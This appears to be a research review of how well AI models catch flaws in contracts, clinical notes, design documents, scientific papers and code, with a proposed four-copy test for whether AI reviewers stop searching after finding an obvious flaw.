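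In the simplest task, the models answered yes or no to whether a document contained any discrepancy. On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected between 90.1% and 95.8% of the altered contracts, depending on the kind of alteration, but its precision never exceeded 49.6%. Its scores imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its answer was useless for telling the two apart. None of the four models exceeded 54.7% accuracy on that collection, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. Some of the false alarms may have been real discrepancies in the original contracts, and the models were modest even by 2025 standards.

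*Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) gives a clearer breakdown of the errors for a newer open model, Qwen-3.5 27B. The model was given contracts and statements about them, and asked whether each contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention the matter. Of 220 statements that a contract contradicted, the model identified 164 (75%) and labelled 44 as supported. Of about 903 statements on matters that the contract did not mention, it labelled 144 as supported and 120 as contradicted, so in 29% of these cases it treated a missing term as if the contract contained one.

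*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test that makes the client's interests explicit. The model gets a business scenario and a clause proposed by the other side, and has to list the risks to its client. The answer key has three to six points per clause, taken from official commentary written by a lawyer-supervised committee. XLaw-JP-27B, the small open model the paper is named after, covered 24% of those points after extra training on contracts. This is a reason for caution about small specialized models, but it does not show how leading models would perform.

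Few of the comparisons with lawyers produce a usable miss rate. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes 19 contract reviews that three senior attorneys scored without knowing who had written them. The human lawyer averaged 4.56 out of 10, the specialized product Ivo 4.52, and Claude for Word 3.50. Issue spotting was only one of five criteria, which also covered things like formatting, and the comparison included only one human lawyer. Still, the low human score suggests that one lawyer's list of problems would make a poor answer key.

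Other results favor the models. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites earlier work in the same series that found leading models matched or exceeded human reviewers on routine contract review. In the study described in LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), legal AI tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of high-risk outputs, general AI tools did so in 55%, and lawyers never did. But a lawyer drafting a contract may notice a risk without writing a warning, so this result doesn't show that the lawyers missed every risk.

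LegalOn, which sells contract software, compared 11 AI systems for *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026), using 21 guidelines and 3,282 head-to-head reviews. In Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), the company reports that general-purpose models often identified the right topic but missed the legal standard. For example, a model might find the clause on assigning the contract to someone else but fail to flag that it doesn't meet the client's requirements. LegalOn has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the distinction matters for scoring because a test that gives credit for mentioning the topic will understate the miss rate.

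Real flaws to test on are also scarce. *ContraVis* (2026) tested its tool for finding contradictions within a contract on artificial examples because there was no known public collection of naturally occurring ones. The models in Mahmud's chip test missed real faults three times as often as seeded ones, so miss rates measured on contracts with seeded flaws could be too low as well.

### Flaws that consist of something absent

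The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine. AI scribes draft clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model, called a judge, often checks each note against the transcript, which determines what the note should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges detect missing information.

The researchers could not use clinicians' notes as an answer key because all 98 that they checked differed from their transcripts in at least one important way, most often because facts were missing. Instead, they extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes, and made flawed copies with one known error each. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

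The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, which varied in what it checked, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they asked it. They first measured how often the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

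When given one note at a time, as in real use, the version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version flagged 42.3% of the notes with omissions but also 32.1% of the clean ones.

Telling the judge to check for completeness raised detections and false alarms together, much as lowering a reporting threshold would. Repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not produce a usable detector either. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the model no text to compare with the transcript. They cite an earlier test by Fu and colleagues, AbsenceBench, in which models were far better at finding insertions than deletions, even with the original and edited documents side by side.

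The judges improved when the researchers replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a series of smaller ones:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

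This procedure caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper method, which used a single call to have a reasoning-enabled model list and check the facts, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. When the omission was graded critical, the first method caught 39.7% and the second 58.9%. The second method still missed 63% of the notes with omissions and 41% of those with a critical omission.

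The list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on the paired test. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, while a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Averaging those verdicts hides an omission, because one missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than three points. When the researchers set averaging and the rule about critical facts to each flag 2.1% of clean notes, averaging caught 7.6% of the omissions and the rule caught 20.6%.

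Both methods missed nearly all omissions when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. The single-call method caught four of 57 such cases, and the fact-by-fact rule caught none. A contract could have the same kind of gap, for instance if a summary of terms mentioned a cap on liability but no operative clause set one.

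The exact rates apply mainly to one family of judge models, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. Reasoning raised the simple judge's paired score from 0.570 to 0.670. A Gemini judge detected about a fifth of the omissions on single notes, with few false alarms, but it was much better at detecting added or altered content. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

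Contracts and requirements are harder to check for omissions because there is no transcript to compare them against. The list of expected items has to come from somewhere else, such as a term sheet, the client's standard positions, the relevant law or interviews with future users. Liu and colleagues' 41 questions are one such list. An item-by-item check can't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down.

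A model can fill in the list from its knowledge of similar documents, but it then tends to include only the usual terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid terms in contracts and asked models and lawyers to infer them. In a contract for bottles, some lawyers chose a common arrangement that limited recovery to signed purchase orders, although the parties had tied the obligation to forecasts. On a follow-up question, the models overwhelmingly chose the same wrong answer. For one familiar type of agreement, the models were just as accurate without seeing any of the contract's language. A list built this way will help with standard protections but will probably omit the unusual term that a particular client needed.

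### Requirements, drawings and circuits

Evidence on design review is limited, and much of it doesn't include a miss rate. In the clearest results for requirements, from Shefa and colleagues, the best Anthropic model tested detected a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified.

Older studies of requirements mostly measured things other than miss rates. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Mahbub and colleagues in which GPT-4 identified incomplete requirements better than inconsistent or ambiguous ones. The test measured precision, and a model can be right about most of the gaps it reports and still miss many others, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on clinical notes.

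Broccia and colleagues gave 34 students the requirements for two simple video games, one with 21 seeded problems in 40 requirements and the other with 19 in 39. The problems included vague pronouns, contradictions and conflicting numbers. The students found them less accurately with ChatGPT's help than without it, and they did not finish significantly faster. The students were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show how an experienced engineer would do with a current model. It also doesn't show what a model would miss alone.

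*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) shows how a high detection rate can mislead when a tool flags many items. Its automated probes check whether a specification matches the code. On one system, they flagged 33 of the 43 requirements that professional analysts had flagged, or 77%. But they also flagged 374 of the other 829, which brought the total to 47% of all requirements. Picking the same number at random would have caught about 20 of the 43, only about 13 fewer than the probes did. The analysts had not checked everything, so some of the 374 may be real problems too.

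Relevant information is also difficult to find in drawings. *CivilCADBench* (2026), a test based on civil engineers' design files, points out that most existing work measures how well models read drawings. A model has to read a dimension correctly to notice that it conflicts with another sheet, but it can do so and still miss the conflict.

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing actual review. It has 196 tasks built from real public-sector construction documents, and experts inserted errors such as wrong labels, broken cross-references and changed specification values. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models often failed because they could not find the right sheet or detail. In CRBugBench, by contrast, agents that missed a bug had usually opened the faulty file.

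Software that converted the drawings into structured text and layout data raised agents' average score for finding conflicts between specifications and drawings by 20.8 points. With the same software, their average score for judging whether a label described the element it pointed to fell by 3.6 points. The software came from Nomic, where most of the researchers work. Each agent attempted each task only once. The scores include partial credit, so they can't serve as miss rates.

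The evidence is much stronger for chip design because a simulator can confirm whether a module is faulty. In Mahmud's test, the best reviewer correctly judged both the faulty and the sound version only 77% of the time on the 22 designs that had caused the most trouble.

None of these tests covers threat models or software architecture documents. A team that uses AI to review these would do better to measure the miss rate by planting flaws in its own past documents than to rely on rates from tests on chip modules or requirements.

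### Errors planted in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a useful stand-in for long technical documents because they combine calculations, which a reviewer can check, with arguments and claims about other sources, which are harder to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They then tested 12 review systems, one of them only on the astrophysics papers.

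The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a conflict between methods and results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differed between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers made three altered copies of each paper, normally with one error of each type per copy, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. Three models from different companies judged whether each review identified the error.

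Each cell in the table below gives the detection rate for astrophysics, followed by the rate for machine learning. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long prompt was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses models from three companies and has separate stages for each type of error.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
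|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% / 53.3% | 80.0% / 91.1% | 73.8% / 77.8% | 82.2% / 84.4% | 70.6% / 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% / 57.8% | 79.5% / 91.1% | 75.6% / 91.1% | 72.7% / 84.4% | 61.3% / 81.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long prompt | 26.7% / 60.0% | 91.1% / 86.7% | 71.4% / 71.1% | 55.6% / 75.6% | 61.0% / 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9% / 57.8% | 79.1% / 84.4% | 55.0% / 77.8% | 58.1% / 68.9% | 53.3% / 72.2% |
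| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% / 13.3% | 55.8% / 55.6% | 32.5% / 40.0% | 48.8% / 66.7% | 36.7% / 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% / 0.0% | 13.3% / 4.4% | 2.4% / 11.1% | 26.7% / 28.9% | 11.9% / 11.1% |

The best systems missed 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 19% in machine learning. Every system in the table did worst on citations, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on mathematics in astrophysics. A reviewer often can't tell from the paper alone whether a cited source supports a claim. Claude Code could have looked up the sources online but never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical always retrieves them, and caught 20 percentage points more of the astrophysics citation errors.

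In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this partly to general knowledge of the field being enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors there, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. A contract reviewer may similarly struggle with a clause that depends on an unfamiliar statute or a missing attachment.

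With the same model and tools, replacing the short prompt with the long one raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32.2 percentage points in astrophysics and 38.9 in machine learning. In astrophysics, the agent wrote 21 multi-line programs to check calculations when given the long prompt and none when given the short one. Part of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for reporting errors, because someone who asks for a referee report doesn't necessarily want every wrong decimal listed.

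More severe errors were generally easier to catch. Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The severity of the other errors in the same copy made no measurable difference to whether an error was caught. False alarms were fairly rare on the clean papers, where the judges rated fewer than 10% of most systems' findings as clearly false, not counting the ambiguous ones. Findings about mathematics were much less reliable. For the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

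These rates come from capable systems reviewing short papers with clear, local errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with an error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. Its own small model caught 27% of the errors, and the best rival system caught 21%. Both the errors and the models differ from those in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, so it isn't clear which explains the lower scores. In some misses, the reviewer identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

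### Why one audit found almost every flaw

Liu and Yang (2026) reported a much higher detection rate in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%.

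The three runs on each copy always had the same outcome, so they count as one trial. The result amounts to 23 successes out of 24, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Even the bottom of that range is close to the best total in the paper benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models that reviewed the papers, which may account for some of the difference. The audit was also an easier task because the auditor could test a suspected flaw by entering an imaginary patient's details, changing one and seeing how the predicted risk changed. A typical run used 12 rounds of calculation. A paper reviewer with the right tools can repeat a calculation, but it can't repeat the experiment or ask the authors what they meant.

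The auditor's prompt also listed three kinds of problem to look for: a group of patients with the wrong predicted risk, a risk factor with its effect reversed, and a sudden jump in risk. The prompt did not disclose that anyone had planted flaws, but every planted flaw was one of these kinds. The long prompt in the paper benchmark also described what to check, but the possible errors there were far more varied.

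Most of the planted flaws were large. For the first kind, the researchers lowered a group's log-odds by 1, which would cut a patient's predicted risk from 60% to 36%. The auditor missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals. By contrast, a third of the errors in the paper benchmark were designed to be subtle.

**An ordinary program found all 24 flaws.** Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors that the language model did not get. The result shows that a systematic search could solve the task. Nobody can write a similar program to find every bad argument in a paper or every clause that a client would regret.

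A low reporting threshold seems to explain little of the auditor's high detection rate. The planted flaw was the first problem listed in 68 runs, so the detection rate would have been 94% even if only the first finding had counted. However, the auditor reported an average of ten problems per flawed model. Of all the reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but too small, and about 15% described something that the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models, so it almost never produced a clean report.

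The paper benchmark shows a similar contrast within a single reviewer. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the long prompt caught 91.1% of the numerical errors, many of which it could check by running a program, but only 26.7% of the citation errors, which it would have had to check by fetching a source. GPT-5.5 caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in machine learning without any tools, so the ability to run code isn't the whole explanation. The evidence needed to catch the numerical errors was usually in the paper.

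A reviewer can find some flaws in a contract from the document alone, such as a broken cross-reference, an undefined term or a wrong total. To judge whether an indemnity is too broad or a protection is missing, it also needs to know what the client wants and can accept. A team should plant and score these two kinds of flaw separately, because a reviewer that catches nearly all the broken references may still miss most of the terms that would hurt the client.

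## Testing whether a reviewer stops looking too early

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that they tended to miss an abnormality when the same image contained another one. They called this satisfaction of search because they suspected that a person who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. The missed abnormality may be a cancer even when the one found is harmless. A research review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, cites an estimate that these misses make up as much as a third of the errors in some kinds of radiological reading.

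If language models behave the same way, a developer who sees a serious bug at the top of a review has reason to trust the rest of that review less. CRBugBench can't show whether models do this, because Yang and colleagues scored each review on a single known bug.

### Three explanations for the human effect

The oldest explanation is premature stopping, which means ending the search when more looking would have found something. A radiologist who finds a fracture may feel it explains the patient's pain and move on to the next case.

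Another explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding one target biases the search towards things that resemble it. Biggs and colleagues tested this with a simulated baggage check that had nearly 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when the two items looked alike or belonged together, such as a gun and bullets. They still missed some when the items were identical, so perceptual set can't explain every miss.

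The resource-depletion explanation is that a found target keeps occupying attention and working memory, leaving less of both for the rest of the search. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen once they found it. People also tend to miss a second target if their eyes land on it within about half a second of the first.

Each explanation has a rough counterpart in a language model. An agent chooses when to end its run, so it can stop early. Its notes on the first flaw stay in the text it works from, and could steer it towards similar flaws. Investigating one flaw also uses some of the agent's limited text and time. These are only analogies, and a model's detection rate could also drop for reasons that don't apply to people.

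### Mixed evidence on stopping

Early experiments counted against the idea that people miss a second problem because they stop looking after finding the first. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image. Cain and colleagues later tracked people's eye movements during a simpler search task and found that they rarely stopped immediately after finding the first target.

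Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Satisfaction of search* that total time is a poor measure of searching because it includes the time a person spends examining and reporting the first target. In a 2013 experiment by Berbaum's group, readers, mostly trainees, scrolled through CT scans, which are stacks of image slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and about 12 seconds less on the others. Total time did not change significantly, so it did not reveal the reduced search of the other slices.

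Other results support the idea that people stop looking too early, with some complications. Samuel and colleagues found that radiologists spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities than on those with one, but the readers had a 30-second limit and reached it in more than 80% of cases. In laboratory tasks, people who stopped sooner after a first target were more likely to miss another, and people who expected a second target searched for longer.

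Hollingworth and colleagues designed a new task to measure the search itself. They asked 60 people without radiology training to search photographs of forests and jungles for faint, see-through faces. Each photograph had zero, one or two faces. The researchers used an image-matching program to put some faces where they stood out and others where they blended in. They made three versions of each of 36 scenes, one with an obvious face, one with a subtle face and one with both. Each person saw only one version of a scene and had 30 minutes to search 60 scenes.

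People found the subtle face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when there was also an obvious one. They found the obvious face 95% of the time, whether or not the subtle one was there. The subtle face was in the same place in the same photograph each time, so the drop can't be due to a harder target.

People who missed a subtle face also searched for less time if they had found an obvious one. Hollingworth and colleagues measured search time by subtracting the time people spent reporting a face from their total time on each scene. People searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a subtle face that was alone, compared with 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face and missed the subtle one.

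The researchers repeated a shorter version with 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna. The radiologists found 68.5% of subtle faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an obvious one. They spent 31.9 seconds on scenes where they missed a lone subtle face, but only 21.2 seconds, including the time they took to report a face, on scenes where they found the obvious face and missed the subtle one.

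This is good evidence that stopping early contributes to satisfaction of search, but it doesn't show how much. The researchers didn't control how long anyone searched. People who searched longer after finding an obvious face showed a smaller drop in detection, but the correlation was −0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people. The study included few radiologists, and looking for faces in a forest differs from reading an X-ray. Hollingworth and colleagues also accept that perceptual set and resource depletion may play a part.

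### Four copies of the same artifact

The same design can test a language model. The tester needs a subtle flaw, an obvious flaw and an artifact that is as clean as possible.

1. Make four copies of the artifact: one with only the subtle flaw, one with only the obvious flaw, one with both and one with neither.
2. Have the reviewer check each copy in a new session, with the same request, tools and limits.
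3. Check every report for both flaws, including reports on copies that don't contain them.
4. Compare how often the reviewer reports the subtle flaw when it is alone and when the obvious flaw is also there.
5. Repeat this with many artifacts.

The two flaws must not interfere with each other. If the obvious flaw makes a program crash, a reviewer that runs the code may never reach the subtle one. If the obvious flaw in a contract is a missing liability clause, the subtle flaw can't be an error in that clause. The safest approach is to put the flaws in independent functions or sections.

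The invented results below are for 100 contracts, each in four copies. The obvious flaw is a payment date that contradicts another clause, and the subtle flaw is a missing exception to an indemnity.

| Copy | Reports that included the subtle flaw | Reports that included the obvious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle flaw only | 60 | 1 |
| Obvious flaw only | 2 | 95 |
| Both flaws | 48 | 95 |
| Neither flaw | 2 | 1 |

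The detection rate for the subtle flaw fell from 60% to 48% when the obvious flaw was present. Guessing and lenient scoring can't explain the drop, because on copies without the subtle flaw, the reviewer was credited with finding it in two reports out of 100 whether or not the obvious flaw was there.

To judge whether the drop could be due to chance, the tester should look at the contracts where the two results differ. Suppose that in 20 contracts the reviewer reported the subtle flaw only when it was alone, and in eight only when it was beside the obvious flaw. If the obvious flaw had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. A team would need about 150 contracts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

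Models can also give different answers to the same request, so the results for some of those 28 contracts would differ even without any effect. Running the model several times on each copy and averaging the results reduces this noise. It doesn't replace testing more contracts, because repeated runs on one contract show little about others.

If the reviewer is an agent, the tester can use its log to count the turns it spent reading and searching. A turn is one step in which the agent acts and gets a result. Turns spent confirming or writing up the obvious flaw should not count, for the same reason that Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted reporting time. The tester then compares runs that missed the subtle flaw when it was the only one with runs that found the obvious flaw but missed the subtle one, to see whether the agent searched less in the second group.

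### Why the order of discovery can mislead

A tester might want to measure how often a reviewer that has found the obvious flaw goes on to find the subtle one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation exaggerates the effect of finding the first flaw on finding the second, and can even produce an effect where none exists.

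The forest experiment shows why. When a scene contained both faces, there were five possible outcomes.

| Outcome when both faces were present | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Found both, obvious face first | 41.1% |
| Found both, subtle face first | 5.6% |
| Found only the obvious face | 48.3% |
| Found only the subtle face | 1.4% |
| Found neither | 3.6% |

The usual calculation includes only scenes where people found the obvious face first or found only that face. They went on to find the subtle face in 46% of these scenes (41.1 out of every 89.4). But this leaves out scenes where they found the subtle face first, often because it was easy to see. The 58.3% detection rate for a lone subtle face includes both easy and hard scenes. The second-target rate would therefore be lower even if finding one face had no effect on finding the other.

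Becker and colleagues worked out what the second-target rate should be if there is no effect. Let P be the detection rate for the subtle target when it is alone, and R the detection rate for the obvious target. Let q be the share of double detections in which the obvious target came first. If the two detections are independent, then:

- the chance of finding both, with the obvious target first, is P × R × q
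- the chance of finding only the obvious target is R × (1 − P)

The expected second-target rate is the first of these divided by their sum. R cancels out, leaving:

Expected rate = P·q / (P·q + 1 − P)

In the forest experiment, P is 0.583 and q is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88.

Expected rate = (0.583 × 0.88) / (0.583 × 0.88 + 0.417) = 0.513 / 0.930 = 0.55

The observed rate was 46%, 12 points below 58%. The calculation accounts for about three of those points, and the other nine are evidence of a real effect. Hollingworth and colleagues made this correction, and the effect was still statistically significant.

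Other published effects shrink or disappear under the correction. Becker and colleagues applied it to two of their own experiments, in which students searched for letters on a screen. The usual calculation had shown significant effects in both, and the correction removed them. In data that Adamo and other colleagues had published in 2019, the correction roughly halved the effect but did not remove it.

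The bias grows when the order of discovery varies more. If people had found the obvious face first in only half of the double detections, the expected rate would have been 41%. The uncorrected method would then have shown a 17-point drop even with no real effect.

A language model's report usually doesn't show the order in which the model found the flaws. CRBugBench told agents to rank their findings by severity, so a serious bug would come first even if the agent had found it last. An agent's log may show when the agent first mentioned each flaw, but a model that reviews an artifact in a single reply may leave no such record.

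Becker and colleagues recommend first comparing total detection rates, regardless of order, which were 58.3% and 48.1% in the forest experiment. This is also the best comparison for models, and it needs no correction. The tester should include reports that missed the obvious flaw. A run in which the model barely read the artifact may miss both flaws, so excluding such runs would raise the subtle flaw's detection rate in the copy with both flaws and could hide a real drop.

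### Files with up to nine flaws

*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on program files from GitHub. It used a model to insert one, three, five or nine security flaws into each file, drawn from a standard list of 25 common types. Each model being tested then had to name every type of flaw in the file.

 They tested five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which did best overall.

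| Flaws inserted per file | Detection rate in C | Average number found in C | Detection rate in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 1.9 | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.7 | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 4.2 | 59.4% |

In C code, Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate fell by half as the number of flaws rose from one to nine. Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as effectively "giving up" after finding a few problems. But the average number of flaws Llama found kept rising, from about one to more than four, so it can't have been stopping after its first discovery.

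The experiment doesn't show when a modern agent would stop searching. Its models were old even in December 2025, and they couldn't open other files or run the code. They also had to answer with only a list of codes for flaw types.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no check that the files contained all the requested flaws. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, chose which types of flaw would suit each file and rewrote the code to include them. It was also one of the five models tested, and it had the lowest detection rate in C at every level. If Llama 3.3 70B had always found 94.4% of the flaws that were present, but Qwen2.5-32B had inserted only 49% of the flaws when asked for nine, the measured detection rate would still have fallen to 46.4%.

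The share of perfect answers adds to this doubt. If Llama 3.3 70B had a 46.4% chance of finding each of nine flaws independently, it would have found all nine in about 0.1% of files. It gave a perfect answer for 5.1% of the C files, so the detections were concentrated in certain files. This could be because Qwen2.5-32B inserted the flaws properly in only some files, or because some files were easier to review.

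Adding more flaws may also have made the average flaw harder to find. Each flaw in a file has to be a different type, so a file with nine can't use only the type that fits it best, and some of its flaws may fit badly or be barely noticeable.

The near absence of false alarms is also odd. In the C files with nine flaws, Llama 3.3 70B's precision was 99.98%, or about one wrong answer in more than 4,000. Pushkar and colleagues only assumed that the original GitHub files were free of flaws, so a good reviewer should sometimes have reported a real flaw that wasn't in the answer key, which would have counted as a false alarm.

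The Python results don't fit a simple pattern of stopping early. For four of the five models, the detection rate fell between one and three flaws and then rose again, and Llama 3.3 70B did better with nine flaws than with one. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that several flaws together may trigger stronger associations, or that the models had a different reporting threshold for Python. Differences in the inserted flaws could explain the results just as well.

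The fifth model, Mistral Small 3.2, has identical results for Python and C in all four rows. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error. It is probably the Python set, because it gives Mistral a detection rate of 94.8% for single flaws when no other model exceeded 55.3%. The paper also gives the size of the data set as 40,000 files in one place and about 16,000 in another.

In the experiment, these models' lists were often incomplete when the answer key was long. This is weak evidence that one flaw made another harder to find, because which flaws were present changed along with how many there were.

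### Papers with four errors each

The benchmark of scientific papers allows a different test. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four errors in each altered copy and varied the severity of each independently, so a subtle error could share a copy with a blatant one or with three other subtle ones. If an obvious error distracts reviewers from the rest, they should miss an error more often when the same copy contains another that is blatant.

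There was no clear sign that reviewers stopped looking too early. They caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The difference between blatant and clear was −4.9 percentage points (95% interval −11.8 to +1.2). There was also no significant effect after adjusting for the type of error, the paper and the reviewer.

That interval includes zero, but the test can't rule out a drop of ten points, which is about what Hollingworth and colleagues found in people. The test also compares one kind of neighbor with another. Answering the main question, which is what happens with no neighbor at all, would require copies with a single error. Zubeldia and colleagues did not make these. They estimated that just five papers would require 60 more copies, at a cost close to that of the whole astrophysics benchmark.

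Another test examined whether catching one error made a reviewer more or less likely to catch others in the same paper. For ten review systems, it compared the variation in the number of errors detected per astrophysics paper with the variation expected if every detection were independent. The ratio of observed to expected variation averaged 1.04, close to the value of 1 that indicates independence. If finding one error made reviewers miss others, the counts would vary less between papers and the ratio would tend to fall below 1.

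This result is less informative than it looks because the ratio mostly reflects pairs of errors that could not have affected each other. The 12 errors planted in a paper were spread over three copies, which the reviewer saw separately, so only 18 of the 66 possible pairs were in the same copy. Some papers are also harder to review than others, which raises the ratio and could hide a small effect that lowers it.

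Neither experiment settles whether language models show satisfaction of search. The large drop in the files with several flaws has many possible causes. The papers show no clear effect, but that experiment lacks the most important comparison. A team can test its own reviewer with the four-copy test.

### Other reasons a second flaw goes missing

A drop in the four-copy test may have a cause other than the reviewer stopping too early. The table lists several possible causes and the result that would point to each.

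| Possible cause | What the tester would see |
|---|---|
| Premature stopping | The agent searches less when both flaws are present, ends its run well below its limit, and finds the missing flaw if it has to continue |
| Habitual list length | Reports on all four copies have about the same number of findings, and the drop shrinks when the request asks for a longer list |
| Limited effort | Runs with both flaws reach their limit, and the drop shrinks when the limit is higher |
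| Search tuned to the first flaw | An obvious flaw of a different type causes a bigger drop than one of the same type |
| Noticed but not reported | The agent's notes mention the subtle flaw as often as before, but its reports mention it less |

The four-copy test rules out the explanation that the added flaws are harder to find, because the subtle flaw is identical in both copies that contain it. A test with many flaws can also rule this out if the tester keeps the flaw from the one-flaw file in the versions with three, five and nine flaws, and tracks how often the reviewer finds that flaw.

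**Some reviewers may just write short lists.** On the CRBugBench bugs that people found before merging, GPT-5.5 reported an average of 2.2 problems per review and Claude Opus 5 reported 5.8. If a reviewer usually lists two or three problems, adding a serious bug can make it leave out a smaller one, even if it searched just as carefully.

Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for fuller lists, and their results suggest that stopping too early matters for some models. Claude Opus 4.8's average rose from 2.7 findings to 4.4, and the share of bugs in its top five rose from 70.0% to 75.5%. Claude Opus 5's average rose from 5.8 findings to 9.3, but the share in its top five barely changed.

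With the fuller prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 71.3% of the bugs in its top five, up from 65.6%. It processed 16% less text but wrote about 50% more, including its reasoning, which suggests that the extra bugs didn't come from reading more. It may have reasoned more about the same code, or reported problems it would otherwise have left out.

A tester can check whether the reviewer keeps its list to a fixed length by replacing the obvious flaw with something harmless that the reviewer nearly always comments on, such as strange but correct code. If the report omits the subtle flaw just as often as before, the limit on the list's length is probably the cause.

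**Run length is easy to measure, but it doesn't show on its own whether a reviewer stopped too early.** Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in CRBugBench ended by turn 17, and only 3.5% lasted until turn 50. Half of Claude Opus 5's runs were still going at turn 35. Yang and colleagues think the longer runs may partly explain why Opus 5's reviews were more thorough. But the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol may get more done in each turn. A run ended too early only if the same model would have found more by continuing.

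More turns may not help much either, because in most of the misses the agent had already opened the faulty file and would have needed to reread it.

The tester can check for premature stopping directly by telling the reviewer to continue in the runs where it missed the subtle flaw. The reviewer will sometimes find the flaw just because it got another chance, so the tester needs to do the same for the runs on the copy with only the subtle flaw. In the contract example, the reviewer missed the subtle flaw in 52 contracts with both flaws and in 40 with the subtle flaw alone. Suppose that, when told to continue, it finds the flaw in 20 of the 52 (38%) and eight of the 40 (20%). The higher rate when both flaws are present would suggest that the reviewer had been stopping too early in those runs, although a difference this size could still be due to chance.

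**A reviewer can also notice a flaw and leave it out of the review.** *ProReviewer*, the system for reviewing scientific papers, makes this easier to detect because it keeps a structured log of claims that need checking, open questions and notes as it reads. Every strength and weakness in the review it then writes must cite entries in the log.

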